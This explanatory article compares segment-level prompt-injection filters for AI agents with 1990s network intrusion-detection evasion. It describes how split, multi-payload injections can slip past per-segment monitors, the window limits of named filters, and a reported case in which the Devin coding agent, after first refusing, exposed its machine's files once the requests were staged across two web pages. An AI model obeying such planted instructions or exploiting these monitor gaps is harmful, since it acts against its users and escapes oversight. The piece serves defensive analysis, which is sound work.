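# Split Instructions and Segment-Level Filters: What Network Intrusion Detection Teaches About Monitoring AI Agents

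## What is a segment-level filter, and what is a split instruction?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can read mail, open web pages, query a database or run code, and it uses the results to decide its next step. Outsiders write much of the text that these tools return, which leaves the agent open to attack. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a page, email or document, and an agent that reads it during an ordinary task carries it out against the user's wishes. Developers often place a filter between the tools and the model to catch such instructions. Many of these filters judge text one portion at a time, so an attacker may try to spread the instruction over several portions, hoping that none looks suspicious alone. Operators of computer networks faced a closely related problem in the 1990s, when attackers split their traffic to get past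 intrusion detectors.

### How outside text reaches the model

An agent runs in a loop. The model reads the user's request and either answers it or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the returned text, called the tool output, to the model's context, which is the input it uses to produce its next step. The model then either answers or calls another tool. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, points out that where a developer puts a safety check in this loop affects what the check can see of the conversation and how it can intervene.

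The user's request, the developer's rules and the body of a stranger's email all enter the context as text, and the wording alone does not settle which parts carry authority. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send a finished report to some address. The request is part of the material to summarize if the user wanted a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user told the agent to follow the document's instructions. A filter that reads only the document cannot distinguish the two cases.

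Microsoft's agent-building platform, Foundry, supports scanning at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The tool's response is the natural place to look for indirect injection, and Microsoft's Prompt Shields detector can scan it for instructions hidden in third-party content. However, scanning at that point is still a preview feature, and unless the developer configures it, the tool's response goes to the model unscanned.

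### Scores, thresholds and error rates

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) finds three mechanisms in the widely used open-source detectors: handwritten patterns for known attack phrases, small language models trained to classify text, and lookups that compare new text with stored examples of past attacks. A classifier typically returns a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning the text is more suspicious. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores above it.

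Suppose a filter scores nine texts. Four are attacks, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Five are harmless, with scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
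| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

AUROC summarizes the detector across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The attack scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible attack-harmless pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

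Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. If the filter blocks everything it flags at a threshold of 0.50, one attack in four reaches the model. The attack success rate is then 25% if the model obeys that attack and zero if it ignores it, although the filter's miss rate is the same in both cases.

Published detector scores need careful reading. Munirathinam cites a detector called PromptSentinel-X with an AUROC of 0.9971 and a false positive rate of 0.5%, but objects that its training and test texts came from the same distribution. One of Munirathinam's own detectors raised the false positive rate of the system around it from 0.9% to 3.8% on harmless texts chosen for their attack-like vocabulary. An AUROC measured on whole instructions also may not apply to split ones, because the fragments may score quite differently.

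### Why filters work on segments

A segment is the unit of text that a filter scores at one time. It can be a sentence, a fixed-length chunk, a document or a complete tool output. A segment-level filter scores each segment without access to the others. Its observation window, the amount of text or history available when it scores, is one segment.

Part of the reason is that the classifiers are small. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, far fewer than the models they protect, and accepts 512 tokens at a time. At about four characters of English per token, that is around 2,000 characters, or less than a page of dense print. Meta recommends cutting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel.

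Prompt Shields has a larger limit. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation from the preview period allows 10,000 characters per call for user prompts and the same for documents, and says that longer input causes an error. Microsoft's current page still lists excessive length as a cause of errors but gives the limit on a separate page. TrueFoundry, whose gateway software passes text to the service, also gives a limit of 10,000 characters and warns that longer prompts fail unless they are split into chunks. Another gateway, AISIX, splits the text itself and checks each chunk in a separate call, according to its *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* documentation.

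Google Cloud's Model Armor service now accepts up to 65,536 tokens, or roughly 262,000 characters, for injection detection. If a text is longer and the filter finds nothing, the service reports that it skipped the check, so a developer who reads the result properly will not mistake the text for clean. An earlier Google Cloud page gave a limit of 10,000 tokens, and an older one gave 2,000, with reduced accuracy and no error for longer texts. These increases show that filters need not have short windows. But a higher limit per call only helps if the developer puts the relevant texts into the same call, rather than submitting each tool output separately as it arrives.

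Time is another constraint. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*, a classifier in the open-source toolkit LLM Guard, averaged about 8 to 420 milliseconds per input in the company's benchmarks, depending on the hardware and whether it used an optimized runtime. At that rate, scanning 50 tool outputs one after another would take between 0.4 and 21 seconds. A monitor that rescanned the whole history each time a new output arrived would process 1,275 outputs' worth of text (1 + 2 + ... + 50). Few developers will accept that delay for an agent that a user is waiting on.

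Small segments can also make a filter better at its ordinary job. Protect AI added sentence-by-sentence matching to several of its scanners to improve accuracy, even though this would slow them down. Presumably one bad sentence stands out more by itself than in a long, otherwise harmless document. But checking more segments also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, a harmless document of 20 segments has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

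Blocking a whole document because of one sentence may leave the agent unable to do its task, while a filter that can locate the offending part can remove it and keep the rest usable. Chang and colleagues tested several defences on 40 attack cases in a simulated workplace. A compact classifier and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, both had an attack success rate of 7.5%, or three cases. But the agent completed the user's task in 90% of cases with PromptArmor and only 40% with the classifier. The two defences also use different models to detect injections, so removal may not explain the whole gap.

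### Three ways to lay out the pieces

A split instruction is one whose pieces lie in different segments, so no single segment contains the whole instruction. The pieces can be separated in three ways, and each requires something different from a defender.

The pieces of a split instruction may lie within one document. A filter that scores the whole document processes them together, while a filter that cuts it into sentences or chunks does not. Overlapping the chunks helps partially. F5's *Prompt Guard*, a filter that the company labels experimental and unfit for production, uses chunks of up to 512 tokens that overlap by half by default, so that an injection on a boundary still appears intact in one of them. At the maximum chunk size, any passage of up to about 256 tokens fits whole inside some chunk, and a passage of more than 512 never does. Overlap therefore helps the filter detect a short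 instruction that straddles a cut, but not one whose pieces are several pages apart. F5 also warns that more overlap means processing the same tokens repeatedly.

The pieces may also be in different documents or tool outputs that the agent reads during one task, such as two web pages, or an email and its attachment. Even a filter that scans each document in full misses the connection unless the developer joins the documents before scanning.

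The last layout spreads the pieces over separate calls or sessions. An agent might read one piece on Monday, save it to memory, and read the other on Thursday. A monitor then needs state, a record of earlier input that it can use to judge later input. Provenance, a record of which source each piece of data came from, also helps. Chang and colleagues note that a malicious rule from an untrusted source, once stored in an agent's memory, may later re-enter the context as trusted guidance.

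Their paper, written by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, draws a related but coarser distinction. A single-payload injection specifies the complete attack in one input. A multi-payload injection needs complementary instructions or data from several attacker-controlled inputs, whether the agent encounters them together or in successive interactions. The distinction depends on the number of inputs, not steps, so one web page with instructions for five successive actions is single-payload. So is an instruction scattered over distant paragraphs of one document, even though a filter working on chunks would never process the whole instruction at once. The authors warn that defences which inspect inputs independently may miss multi-payload attacks, since a component can look benign in isolation. They infer this from how the defences work and did not measure it, and most of the benchmarks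 they reviewed concentrate on single-payload attacks.

### The Devin case

Chang and colleagues classify six publicly documented attacks, one of which is multi-payload. It targeted Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition. In a demonstration for the security blog Embrace The Red, a researcher placed instructions on two web pages. After reading both, Devin had made the files on its own machine reachable from the public internet and disclosed the address.

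According to Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Devin at first refused the requests, but complied once the researcher separated the harmful actions into stages. This is one demonstration without a controlled comparison, so the change in wording may have contributed as much as the splitting did. The case is also weak evidence about segment-level filters, because the account mentions no separate filter and the splitting got past only the model's own refusals.

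The researcher reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report but did not answer later questions about a fix. The researcher published the account that August, on the 8th according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*. The account describes Devin as it was then, and the agent may well behave differently today.

### What has to go wrong

For a split instruction to do harm, three things must all happen. Every piece has to pass the filter, the agent has to combine the pieces, and the system has to allow the resulting action. The probability of harm is the product of three numbers:

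P(harm) = P(all pieces pass) × P(agent combines them, if they pass) × P(action goes through, if it combines them)

Each additional piece gives the filter another chance to raise a flag, but this helps the defender only if the pieces look at least somewhat suspicious. The bad case is local benignness, in which every piece looks harmless to the monitor but the assembled whole is harmful. The filter then flags pieces about as often as it flags ordinary text. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, three such pieces all get through 97% of the time. What gets through also depends on how the classifier's task is defined. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* model card defines malicious text as text that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it would do damage. Meta dropped the first version's broader "injection" category because it found it too broad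 to be useful. A piece that doesn't explicitly attempt to override earlier instructions falls outside the definition, so a classifier that passes it is working as intended.

The attacker needs the agent to encounter all the pieces, still have them available when it needs them, and treat them as parts of one task. An agent that never opens the second page, or that summarizes the first and loses the relevant detail, will not carry out the plan. Splitting may therefore make the attack less reliable even as it hides the instruction, so a test that measures only whether the filter missed the pieces will overstate the danger.

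Then the action itself must go through. Ordinary permissions may do little to stop it, because a harmful sequence can consist entirely of permitted steps. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which someone alters the description of a tool that an agent already uses. The tool is approved, the database query runs with the analyst's own permissions, and the outgoing call goes to a server on the allowed list. This attack does not involve a split instruction, but a split instruction could have the same result. Devin could open its machine to the internet without asking anyone, and Embrace The Red recommended that a user approve such operations through a channel outside the chat, so that approval does not depend on the model's behaviour.

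## How did splitting traffic defeat the first network intrusion detectors?

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four popular network intrusion detectors with an attack that all four could recognize. When they split the packets carrying the attack into fragments, all four detectors missed it. Better software could fix that failure, but they also described a harder problem. Even a detector that reassembles the fragments may end up with different text from what the target machine reads.

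### Packets, fragments and streams

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets. Each packet has some data and a header, which holds the addresses of the sender and the destination and other details needed to handle the packet. The Internet Protocol (IP) sets the format. Some networks can carry only small packets, so IP lets machines break a large packet into fragments, which the destination reassembles. According to *IP Fragmentation*, an extract from the protocol's standard, the destination groups fragments that share four header values (an identification number, the source, the destination and the protocol) and places each one by its offset, which is its position in the original packet. Offsets are counted in units of eight bytes, according to Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, which reproduces another part of the standard. For example, 24 bytes of data could travel as three fragments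 with offsets of 0, 1 and 2, with a flag in the headers of the first two to show that more fragments follow.

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on top of IP and carries a continuous stream of data between two machines. The sender cuts the stream into TCP segments and gives each a sequence number. These segments are unrelated to the segments of text that a filter scores. The destination uses the sequence numbers to put the data in order and acknowledges what it has received. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender sends the data again. A request to a web server can therefore travel in one TCP segment or one character at a time, and the server reads the same request either way. Each TCP segment travels inside an IP packet, which can be split into fragments, so splitting can happen at both levels at once.

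### A monitor that reads a copy

Most commercial detectors of the 1990s were passive. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* explains that a passive detector reads a copy of the network's traffic, while traffic has to pass through an inline one. A passive detector does not slow the network down, and it does not have to be visible to the machines it monitors.

The detector searches this copy for signatures, which are strings known from earlier attacks. Ptacek and Newsham used an attack called PHF, which exploited a script of that name on web servers. A detector can catch it with little more than a search for the script's name in web requests. But if the name is split across two packets, searching each packet separately will miss it, so the detector has to reassemble the stream as the web server does.

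The detector predicts how the destination machine will handle each packet. It can read the packets but not the destination's memory or settings, and the destination may process a packet differently than predicted or never receive it. Ptacek and Newsham's two main attacks, insertion and evasion, exploit mistakes in this prediction.

### Insertion and evasion

In an insertion attack, the detector accepts a packet that the destination rejects. In an evasion attack, the destination accepts a packet that the detector rejects. The paper illustrates both with a harmless string. Suppose the detector's signature is the word ATTACK, and an attacker sends the word to the destination one letter per packet:

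| Attack | What happens | Destination reads | Detector reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | The attacker adds an X, which only the detector accepts | ATTACK | ATXTACK |
| Evasion | The detector rejects the second A, which the destination accepts | ATTACK | ATTCK |

The destination gets the whole word in both cases, and the detector finds no match in either.

Insertion works when the detector is less strict than the destination, and evasion works when it is stricter. Making the detector reject anything irregular to prevent insertion therefore allows evasion whenever the destination is more forgiving. No level of strictness is right for every destination, so the detector has to match the particular machine it protects, including that machine's faults.

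Ptacek and Newsham concede that real attacks are not this neat, because an attacker usually can't inject arbitrary characters into a stream. But an attacker who makes the detector lose track of the sequence numbers doesn't need to disguise individual letters, because the detector can no longer reconstruct the rest of the connection. Vulnerability to insertion was the most common weakness in the products they tested, but they considered evasion easier to exploit and more damaging, because an entire session can pass in packets the detector ignores.

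### What the four products missed

The products were RealSecure from Internet Security Systems, NetRanger from WheelGroup, SessionWall-3 from AbirNet and NFR from Network Flight Recorder. For most of the tests, Ptacek and Newsham used a quiet network of three machines: the detector, a target running the FreeBSD 2.2 operating system, and a machine that generated the packets. A program on the target printed whatever text its networking software delivered, so they could compare the detector's alarms with what had arrived. If a detector missed an attack, they restarted it and repeated the test several times, then checked that it still caught the attack in its plain form.

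Some of their results are below. A checksum is a number calculated from a packet's contents so that the receiver can detect damage. The target discards packets whose checksum is wrong, so an alarm on such a packet is a mistake, because the detector has read text that the target never accepted.

| How the attack string travelled | Correct result | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
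| In one TCP segment | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| One character per TCP segment, in order | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| In IP fragments, in order | Alarm | None | None | None | None |
| With wrong IP checksums | None | Alarm | None | None | Alarm |
| With wrong TCP checksums | None | Alarm | Alarm | None | Alarm |
| In the packet that opens the connection | Alarm | Alarm | None | None | Alarm |

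The second and third rows matter most here. All four products caught the string when it arrived one character at a time, because their software could rejoin a TCP stream in the simplest case. Splitting alone therefore did not defeat them. They failed when the split happened at the IP level, even though the fragments arrived in order and without duplicates or conflicts.

NFR, a programmable monitoring engine rather than a finished detector, failed for a slightly different reason from the rest. In a separate test, it correctly reassembled a fragmented packet of a simpler protocol, but it could not match patterns in a TCP stream that had arrived in fragments. Ptacek and Newsham took this discrepancy as a sign that nobody had tested the product in any depth.

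The tests were limited to one attack string and one target operating system, and the copy of NFR was a beta version. WheelGroup sold NetRanger only with its own hardware, so Ptacek and Newsham tested it over the internet with help from an organization that owned one, and they could not run every test. They also warned readers not to rank the products by number of failures, since one missing feature could make a product fail a whole group of tests. These limits cast little doubt on the fragment result, which was the same for every product. The tests can't show how often real attackers used the method. Ptacek and Newsham had no data on that, and wrote only that they had no reason to think skilled attackers weren't already using it.

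Ziemba, Reed and Traina (1995), in *Security Considerations*, had already described how fragmentation could cause trouble for packet filters, the simpler defences that routers use to decide what to let through. An attacker could, for example, make the fragments so small that no single one held enough information for the filter to judge. Intrusion detectors had received less attention. Paxson's *Bro*, which appeared in the same month as Ptacek and Newsham's paper, independently described several of the same attacks. Paxson knew of no earlier work on attacks designed to subvert a network intrusion detector, apart from one discussion of heavy load.

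### Failing to reassemble, and reassembling differently

A detector may inspect packets one at a time without reassembling them, or it may reassemble them into something different from what the destination reads. People often confuse these two faults, which have different remedies.

A detector that fails to reassemble fragments can be fixed in software. A programmer has to make it store the fragments until all of them have arrived, put them in order and only then search the result. This can go wrong in many ways. Fragments may arrive out of order or twice, and a badly written program might start as soon as the fragment marked as last arrives, even though earlier ones are still on their way. The code that handles incoming TCP data in 4.4BSD, the system on which FreeBSD was based, ran to more than 2,000 lines. But this is ordinary engineering, because if the fragments fit together without conflict,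 their offsets determine the result, and the detector can read the offsets as well as the destination can.

Some differences in reassembly are also plain bugs. A detector that doesn't verify checksums will include data that the destination discards, and verifying them fixes the problem. Cases are harder when the packets can be interpreted in more than one way and nothing in the traffic indicates which interpretation the destination will use.

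Overlapping fragments are the clearest example. Two fragments may supply different data for the same position. In Ptacek and Newsham's illustration, the earlier data spells ATTACK, and a later fragment puts an H where the K was. Windows NT and Solaris kept the K and read ATTACK, while most other systems took the H and read ATTACH. A detector that has received every fragment, in order and undamaged, still has to know which system the destination runs. Even a single rule for each system is not quite enough, because Solaris 2.6 kept the old data when IP fragments overlapped in this way but took the new data when TCP segments did.

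The 1998 evidence for this second fault comes mainly from the operating systems. Ptacek and Newsham write that SessionWall-3 and NFR handled overlapping TCP segments differently from the target, but their results table lists both as passing the overlap tests. The IP fragment tests could show little about overlaps, because the detectors failed at an earlier step.

*Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used detectors that do reassemble traffic, Suricata, Snort and Zeek, against four families of operating system. It used nine ways in which two fragments or TCP segments can overlap, which gives 36 combinations for each protocol. With IPv4, Suricata's reassembly differed from the operating system's in 22% of the combinations, Snort's in 11% and Zeek's in 25%. With TCP, the figures were 3%, 3% and 31%. Zeek applies the same rule to every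 machine, while operators can configure Suricata and Snort to follow the rules of the machine they protect. These percentages count kinds of overlap, not successful attacks, so even 3% is not reassuring, because an attacker needs only one mismatch and can choose which to use.

No standard has settled how machines handle overlapping data. Ptacek and Newsham thought the IP standard suggested favouring new data for this kind of overlap, but as Aubard and colleagues point out, the standards for TCP and version 4 of IP do not prescribe any behaviour. *Handling of Overlapping IPv6 Fragments* (Krishnan, 2009) updated the specification for version 6 of IP to forbid overlaps altogether. Yet when Aubard and colleagues sent each kind of overlap separately, every operating system they tested still reassembled at least six of the nine, so the rule does not help a detector much.

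Implementations also seem to vary more than previously assumed. A follow-up paper, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), tested all arrangements of up to three overlapping fragments or TCP segments and found 15 behaviours among 23 implementations. Suricata and Snort use rules derived from pairs, but the researchers could work out from the pairs what would happen with three for only 25 of 61 implementations. A detector may therefore have the correct rule for every pair and still misread a triplet.

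### Three sources of ambiguity

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, sorted the openings for evasion by what the detector lacks:

- **Complete analysis of the protocol.** A detector that doesn't reassemble fragments belongs here, and so does one that reassembles them only when they arrive in order.
- **Knowledge of the destination's software.** Different systems resolve the same conflict differently, as with overlapping fragments.
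- **Knowledge of the network's layout.** The detector may be unable to tell whether a packet will reach the destination at all.

Every packet carries a counter, the time to live, which each router reduces by one. When the counter reaches zero, the router discards the packet. Suppose the detector sits after the tenth router and the destination after the twelfth. A packet that starts with a count of eleven will pass the detector, but the eleventh router will discard it. This is an insertion, because the detector has read a packet that the destination never received. It happens even though nothing was wrong with the packet and the detector processed it correctly.

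Handley and colleagues argue that a careful enough programmer can deal with the first source, but that removing the other two requires information from outside the traffic. Ptacek and Newsham's list of nine ambiguities supports this. To resolve them, a detector would need to know the destination's operating system in six cases, the network's layout in two and the destination's configuration in one. Even this might not be enough, because a machine that is short of memory drops packets it would otherwise accept, and the detector can't easily tell when this happens. The attacker may know more than the detector, since probing a machine can reveal how it behaves.

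The number of possible readings can grow exponentially, which makes it hard for the detector to consider them all. If the only doubt is whether the destination always keeps the old data or always keeps the new, there are two readings. But if an attacker sends two versions of each character and uses the time to live to control which version arrives, every position is a separate choice, and a stretch of k characters has 2^k possible readings. Four characters give 16 readings, and 20 give more than a million. Many of those readings would be nonsense, but the detector would have to rule them out, and any that happened to match a signature would cause a false alarm.

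The detector could also wait for the destination to acknowledge data before acting on it. This helps with packets that never arrive. But an acknowledgement only confirms that the destination accepted some data for every position up to a certain point in the stream, so if two packets carry conflicting data for the same position, the detector still can't tell which version the destination kept.

The detector could also raise an alarm about the odd traffic itself. Ptacek and Newsham recommend this as better than nothing, and think a connection made up entirely of overlapping TCP segments is almost certainly an attack. Handley and colleagues are less hopeful, because ordinary networks produce a fair amount of strange but innocent traffic, including overlapping fragments with conflicting data, so such alarms will often be false. Even when an alarm is right, the operator learns only that someone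 may be attempting something, not what. Handley and colleagues preferred a normalizer, a device that rewrites traffic into one unambiguous form before the detector reads it.

### Fail-open monitors and the cost of remembering

A safeguard fails open if things can get through when it stops working, and fails closed if they cannot. A good firewall fails closed. If it crashes, no traffic passes, so the network behind it is cut off but safe. A passive detector can only fail open, because traffic flows whether or not it is running. An attacker who disables the detector can therefore continue without being detected by it.

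A detector needs memory to reassemble split traffic. It must keep each fragment until the others arrive, and it must keep a record of every open TCP connection. Reassembly therefore gives attackers a new way to disable the detector, which is to fill its memory with large numbers of fragments whose remaining parts never arrive. The machines on the network face the same problem, but each stores only the traffic addressed to it, while the detector has to store traffic for all of them.

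To avoid running out of memory, the detector must eventually discard old fragments, but unless it does so at the same time as the destination, the two can reassemble traffic differently. Suppose the detector discards incomplete packets after 30 seconds and the destination after 60. If the second half of a packet arrives 45 seconds after the first, the destination completes the packet, but the detector no longer has the first half. This is an evasion. If the time limits are reversed, the detector assembles a packet that the destination never completes, which is an insertion. TCP connections raise the same problem because they can stay open indefinitely without any data passing, so a patient attacker can wait until the detector stops tracking one.

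A detector can run out of processing time as well as memory. Many systems of the period kept fragments in a simple ordered list and searched it from the beginning whenever a new one arrived. In the worst case, the thousandth fragment must be compared with 999 others, and storing all thousand takes 499,500 comparisons (0 + 1 + ... + 999). Doubling the number of fragments roughly quadruples the work. A detector that falls behind starts to lose packets before examining them.

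Paxson describes this kind of overload as a two-phase attack, in which the attacker first swamps the monitor and then carries out the intrusion it would normally catch. An overloaded monitor could shed load, for example by ignoring web traffic for a while, but an attacker who knows which traffic it ignores will use that traffic for the intrusion. Paxson suggests keeping the monitor's capacity and usual load secret, so that an attacker can't be sure the first phase has worked. This is a modest defence, but it takes almost no effort.

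NetRanger could also block traffic, by instructing a router to refuse packets from an attacker's address. Ptacek and Newsham thought such features might do more harm than good, because the sender of a packet can forge its source address. Someone could fake an attack that appeared to come from an important server, and the detector would then cut the network off from that server.

Paxson's Bro had a more limited fallback. If the monitor crashed, a simpler program recorded the same traffic without analysing it. As Paxson notes, an intruder could then avoid real-time detection but would still leave a record to examine later, unless the intrusion happened in the short gap before recording began.

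## What did network defenders build in response, and what did it cost?

The normalizer that Handley and colleagues proposed in 2001 changes traffic so that the detector and the destination can interpret it in only one way. The detector then doesn't have to predict how each destination will read it. This closed most of the openings they could find, but it also broke some legitimate uses of the network and needed memory that an attacker could try to fill. Other researchers sought similar protection by learning how each machine reassembles traffic, or by moving inspection onto the machines themselves. None of these approaches fully solved the problem. In tests published in 2025, widely used detectors still reassembled traffic differently from the machines they protect.

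### How the normalizer removes ambiguity

The normalizer sits on the link between the internet and a site's own network, in front of the detector, and every incoming packet passes through it. A firewall often sits in the same place, but it decides which services outsiders can reach. A normalizer lets outsiders reach those services and only ensures that the detector can follow what they send. One device can do both jobs.

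Handley and colleagues illustrate the method with a string of four letters. An attacker sends two conflicting versions of each letter, so the destination might end up with "root", "nice" or any of 14 other strings. The normalizer keeps the first version of each letter to arrive and overwrites any later version that differs. In their example the result is "noct", which is meaningless, but the detector and the destination both receive it, so the normalizer doesn't have to work out what the destination would have read otherwise.

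For this to work, the normalizer has to remember what it has already passed on. With TCP, it keeps a copy of the data until the destination acknowledges it, and compares any retransmission with that copy. In *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization*, Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008) single out reliably detecting inconsistent retransmissions as particularly challenging.

IP fragments get a similar treatment:

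1. The normalizer holds incoming fragments until it has a complete packet.
2. If fragments overlap and disagree, it settles the conflict itself or drops the packet. This does no harm to a working connection, because a correct sender doesn't produce conflicting fragments.
3. It forwards the whole packet. If the packet is too large for the internal network, it splits it again, this time without overlaps.

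IP's rules allow a router to reassemble packets, although routers normally don't, so this step does not interfere with ordinary communication. Another group had the same basic idea at about the same time and called its device a protocol scrubber. Handley and colleagues went further by trying to list every ambiguity and working out what each correction would break.

### Seventy-three corrections and their side effects

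They did this by going through the packet headers field by field. For each field, they asked what values it could take, how an attacker might exploit them, what a normalizer could do about it, and how that would affect legitimate traffic. This produced 73 normalizations: 24 for IP, 38 for TCP, two for UDP (a simpler alternative to TCP that keeps no connection) and nine for ICMP, which carries error messages and diagnostics. Their program, norm, performed 54 of them. They had not yet written or tested the other 19.

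Many of these corrections cost nothing. Discarding a packet with a wrong checksum, for example, harms no one and saves the detector from checking it. Others interfere with legitimate traffic:

| Part of the header | What an attacker can do | Correction | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to live | Send a packet that passes the detector but expires before it reaches the destination | Raise low values to more than the longest path inside the site | Breaks traceroute, a tool that maps routes with packets that expire early, and lets a packet caught in a routing loop through the normalizer circulate forever |
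| "Don't fragment" flag | Send a packet too large for an internal link, so that a router discards it after the detector has read it | Clear the flag | Stops senders from discovering the largest packet a path can carry, which may slow connections |
| IP options | Make different machines interpret the packet differently | Remove the options | Disables source routing, which engineers use to diagnose faults |

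Most normalizations are optional, so each site can decide which side effects it will accept. Handley and colleagues worried that sites would give up the long-term usefulness of the protocols for short-term convenience. For instance, one bit in the IP header is unused and must be zero. Some machines discard packets with the bit set, and others may accept them. A normalizer could discard these packets, but norm sets the bit to zero and forwards them. If the protocol later gives the bit a meaning, connections that use it will lose the new feature but continue to work.

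They also corrected fields for which they knew of no attack. They reasoned that ambiguities are subtle, so a designer may overlook an attack, but a correction can still stop it by removing the ambiguity it depends on. This is an advantage over a list of signatures, which covers only known attacks.

It also means that the normalizer alters a lot of innocent traffic. In an ordinary recording of 100,000 packets from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's internet link, norm made 112,308 corrections, more than one per packet on average. All but 757 were to IP fields, and most were simple changes such as raising the time to live.

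A normalizer can't remove every ambiguity. TCP lets a sender mark a position in the data as urgent. If the sender transmits "robot" and marks the letter b, the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on one of its settings. Both readings are valid, and nothing in the packet shows which one the program will get. Handley and colleagues considered this case harmless in practice because every protocol they knew of fixed the setting for the whole connection, which leaves the detector only two readings to follow. But normalization doesn't work when the meaning of the data depends on the program that reads it, which is rare in TCP but normal for a language model.

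### How fast it ran

Handley and colleagues tested norm on a PC that cost less than $1,000 and had a 1.1 GHz processor. The program read recorded packets from one area of memory and wrote the results to another, so the figures don't include the work of moving packets on and off the network.

| Test traffic | Packets per second |
|---|---|
| Laboratory recording, copied without any checks | 727,270 |
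| Laboratory recording, with TCP headers replaced by UDP headers | 378,000 |
| Laboratory recording, unchanged | 101,000 |
| Laboratory recording, with every TCP packet duplicated | 60,220 |
| Laboratory recording, cut into small fragments and slightly shuffled | 9,989 |
| Laboratory recording, cut into small fragments and heavily shuffled | 4,829 |

The last two rows count packets after reassembly. With all its checks on, norm handled ordinary traffic at about a seventh of the speed of plain copying. Most of the slowdown came from TCP, which needs more checks than UDP and a record of every connection. The program still processed 101,000 packets, or 397 megabits, a second. Its designers concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a link like theirs, which carried 100 megabits a second in each direction.

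Fragments took much more work to process. The fragmented recording contained about 30 fragments for every original packet, and heavy shuffling forced norm to hold parts of up to 335 packets at once. It could then accept only 41 megabits of fragments a second, so an attacker who filled a 100-megabit link with them would force it to start discarding traffic. The hardware is long out of date, but a normalizer on newer hardware would still be slowest on the traffic an attacker would choose to send.

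### Attacks on the normalizer

A normalizer can fail closed because traffic has to pass through it, whereas a passive detector fails open. If the normalizer runs short of memory, it can drop the connections it can no longer follow. An attacker who floods it may therefore cause it to cut off legitimate users, but doesn't get ambiguous traffic through. Overloading the normalizer's processor only makes it forward packets more slowly.

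To defend itself, the normalizer sets a fixed limit on the memory it uses for fragments and discards the oldest ones when that memory is full. The fragments of a genuine packet tend to arrive close together, so an attacker must send false ones at a very high rate to push genuine ones out.

TCP is harder because connections can last for hours. Norm normally keeps whatever records it needs. When its memory use suggests an attack, it is designed to create a record only after a machine inside the site has sent something on the connection. This helps because an outsider who fakes any number of connection attempts still cannot make internal machines send anything on connections that don't exist. Some legitimate traffic slows down while this rule is in force.

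Even deciding when to delete a connection's record takes care. Either side can end a TCP connection abruptly with a packet called a reset, but the reset may get lost, or the destination may reject it. Deleting the record too early lets an attacker continue on an untracked connection, while never deleting records fills the normalizer's memory. The normalizer therefore sends the destination a short query after each reset it forwards, and deletes the record only when the reply confirms that the connection has closed.

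A restart causes a similar problem, which Handley and colleagues call the cold start. A normalizer that has just restarted has no record of the connections already open. The earlier protocol scrubber cut them all off, because it required every connection to begin with TCP's opening exchange. Accepting every unfamiliar packet as part of a real connection is no better, because a flood of false packets would fill the normalizer's memory. Restarts are routine, since operators have to update settings and recover leaked memory, and an attacker can hold a connection open until the next restart.

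The normalizer solves this by checking whether the machine inside the site has the connection. When a packet for an unknown connection arrives from outside, the normalizer removes its data and lowers its sequence number by one, which turns it into a query that the machine will acknowledge only if the connection exists. The normalizer forwards the query and creates a record only if an acknowledgement comes back. The removed data isn't lost, because a TCP sender keeps resending data until it gets an acknowledgement.

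This method cannot recover the window scale, a multiplier for the amount of data each machine will accept at once. The two machines may agree on it when a connection opens, and they never repeat it. Without it, the normalizer can't determine whether the destination will accept a given packet. The normalizer would have to keep the value in storage that survives restarts, or else prevent machines from using window scaling, which would slow down fast long-distance connections.

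The normalizer also protects mainly in one direction. It cleans incoming traffic before the detector reads it, but traffic from inside the site reaches the detector first. A site worried about attacks by its own users needs a second normalizer on the other side of the detector.

### How much memory reassembly needs

Dharmapurikar and Paxson (2005), in *Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries*, measured how much memory a device needs to put TCP packets back in order, using recordings from five sites with between 3,000 and 50,000 machines. When a packet arrives ahead of one that should precede it, there is a gap in the data, and the device has to hold the later data until the gap closes. This takes little memory in ordinary traffic. In each recording, between 85% and 97% of gaps had fewer than three packets waiting behind them, and the largest buffer needed in any recording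 was 560 kilobytes. Some of the recordings were short or sampled, which would make gaps look rarer than they are, but the 560-kilobyte figure came from a site where specialized hardware had captured the traffic in full.

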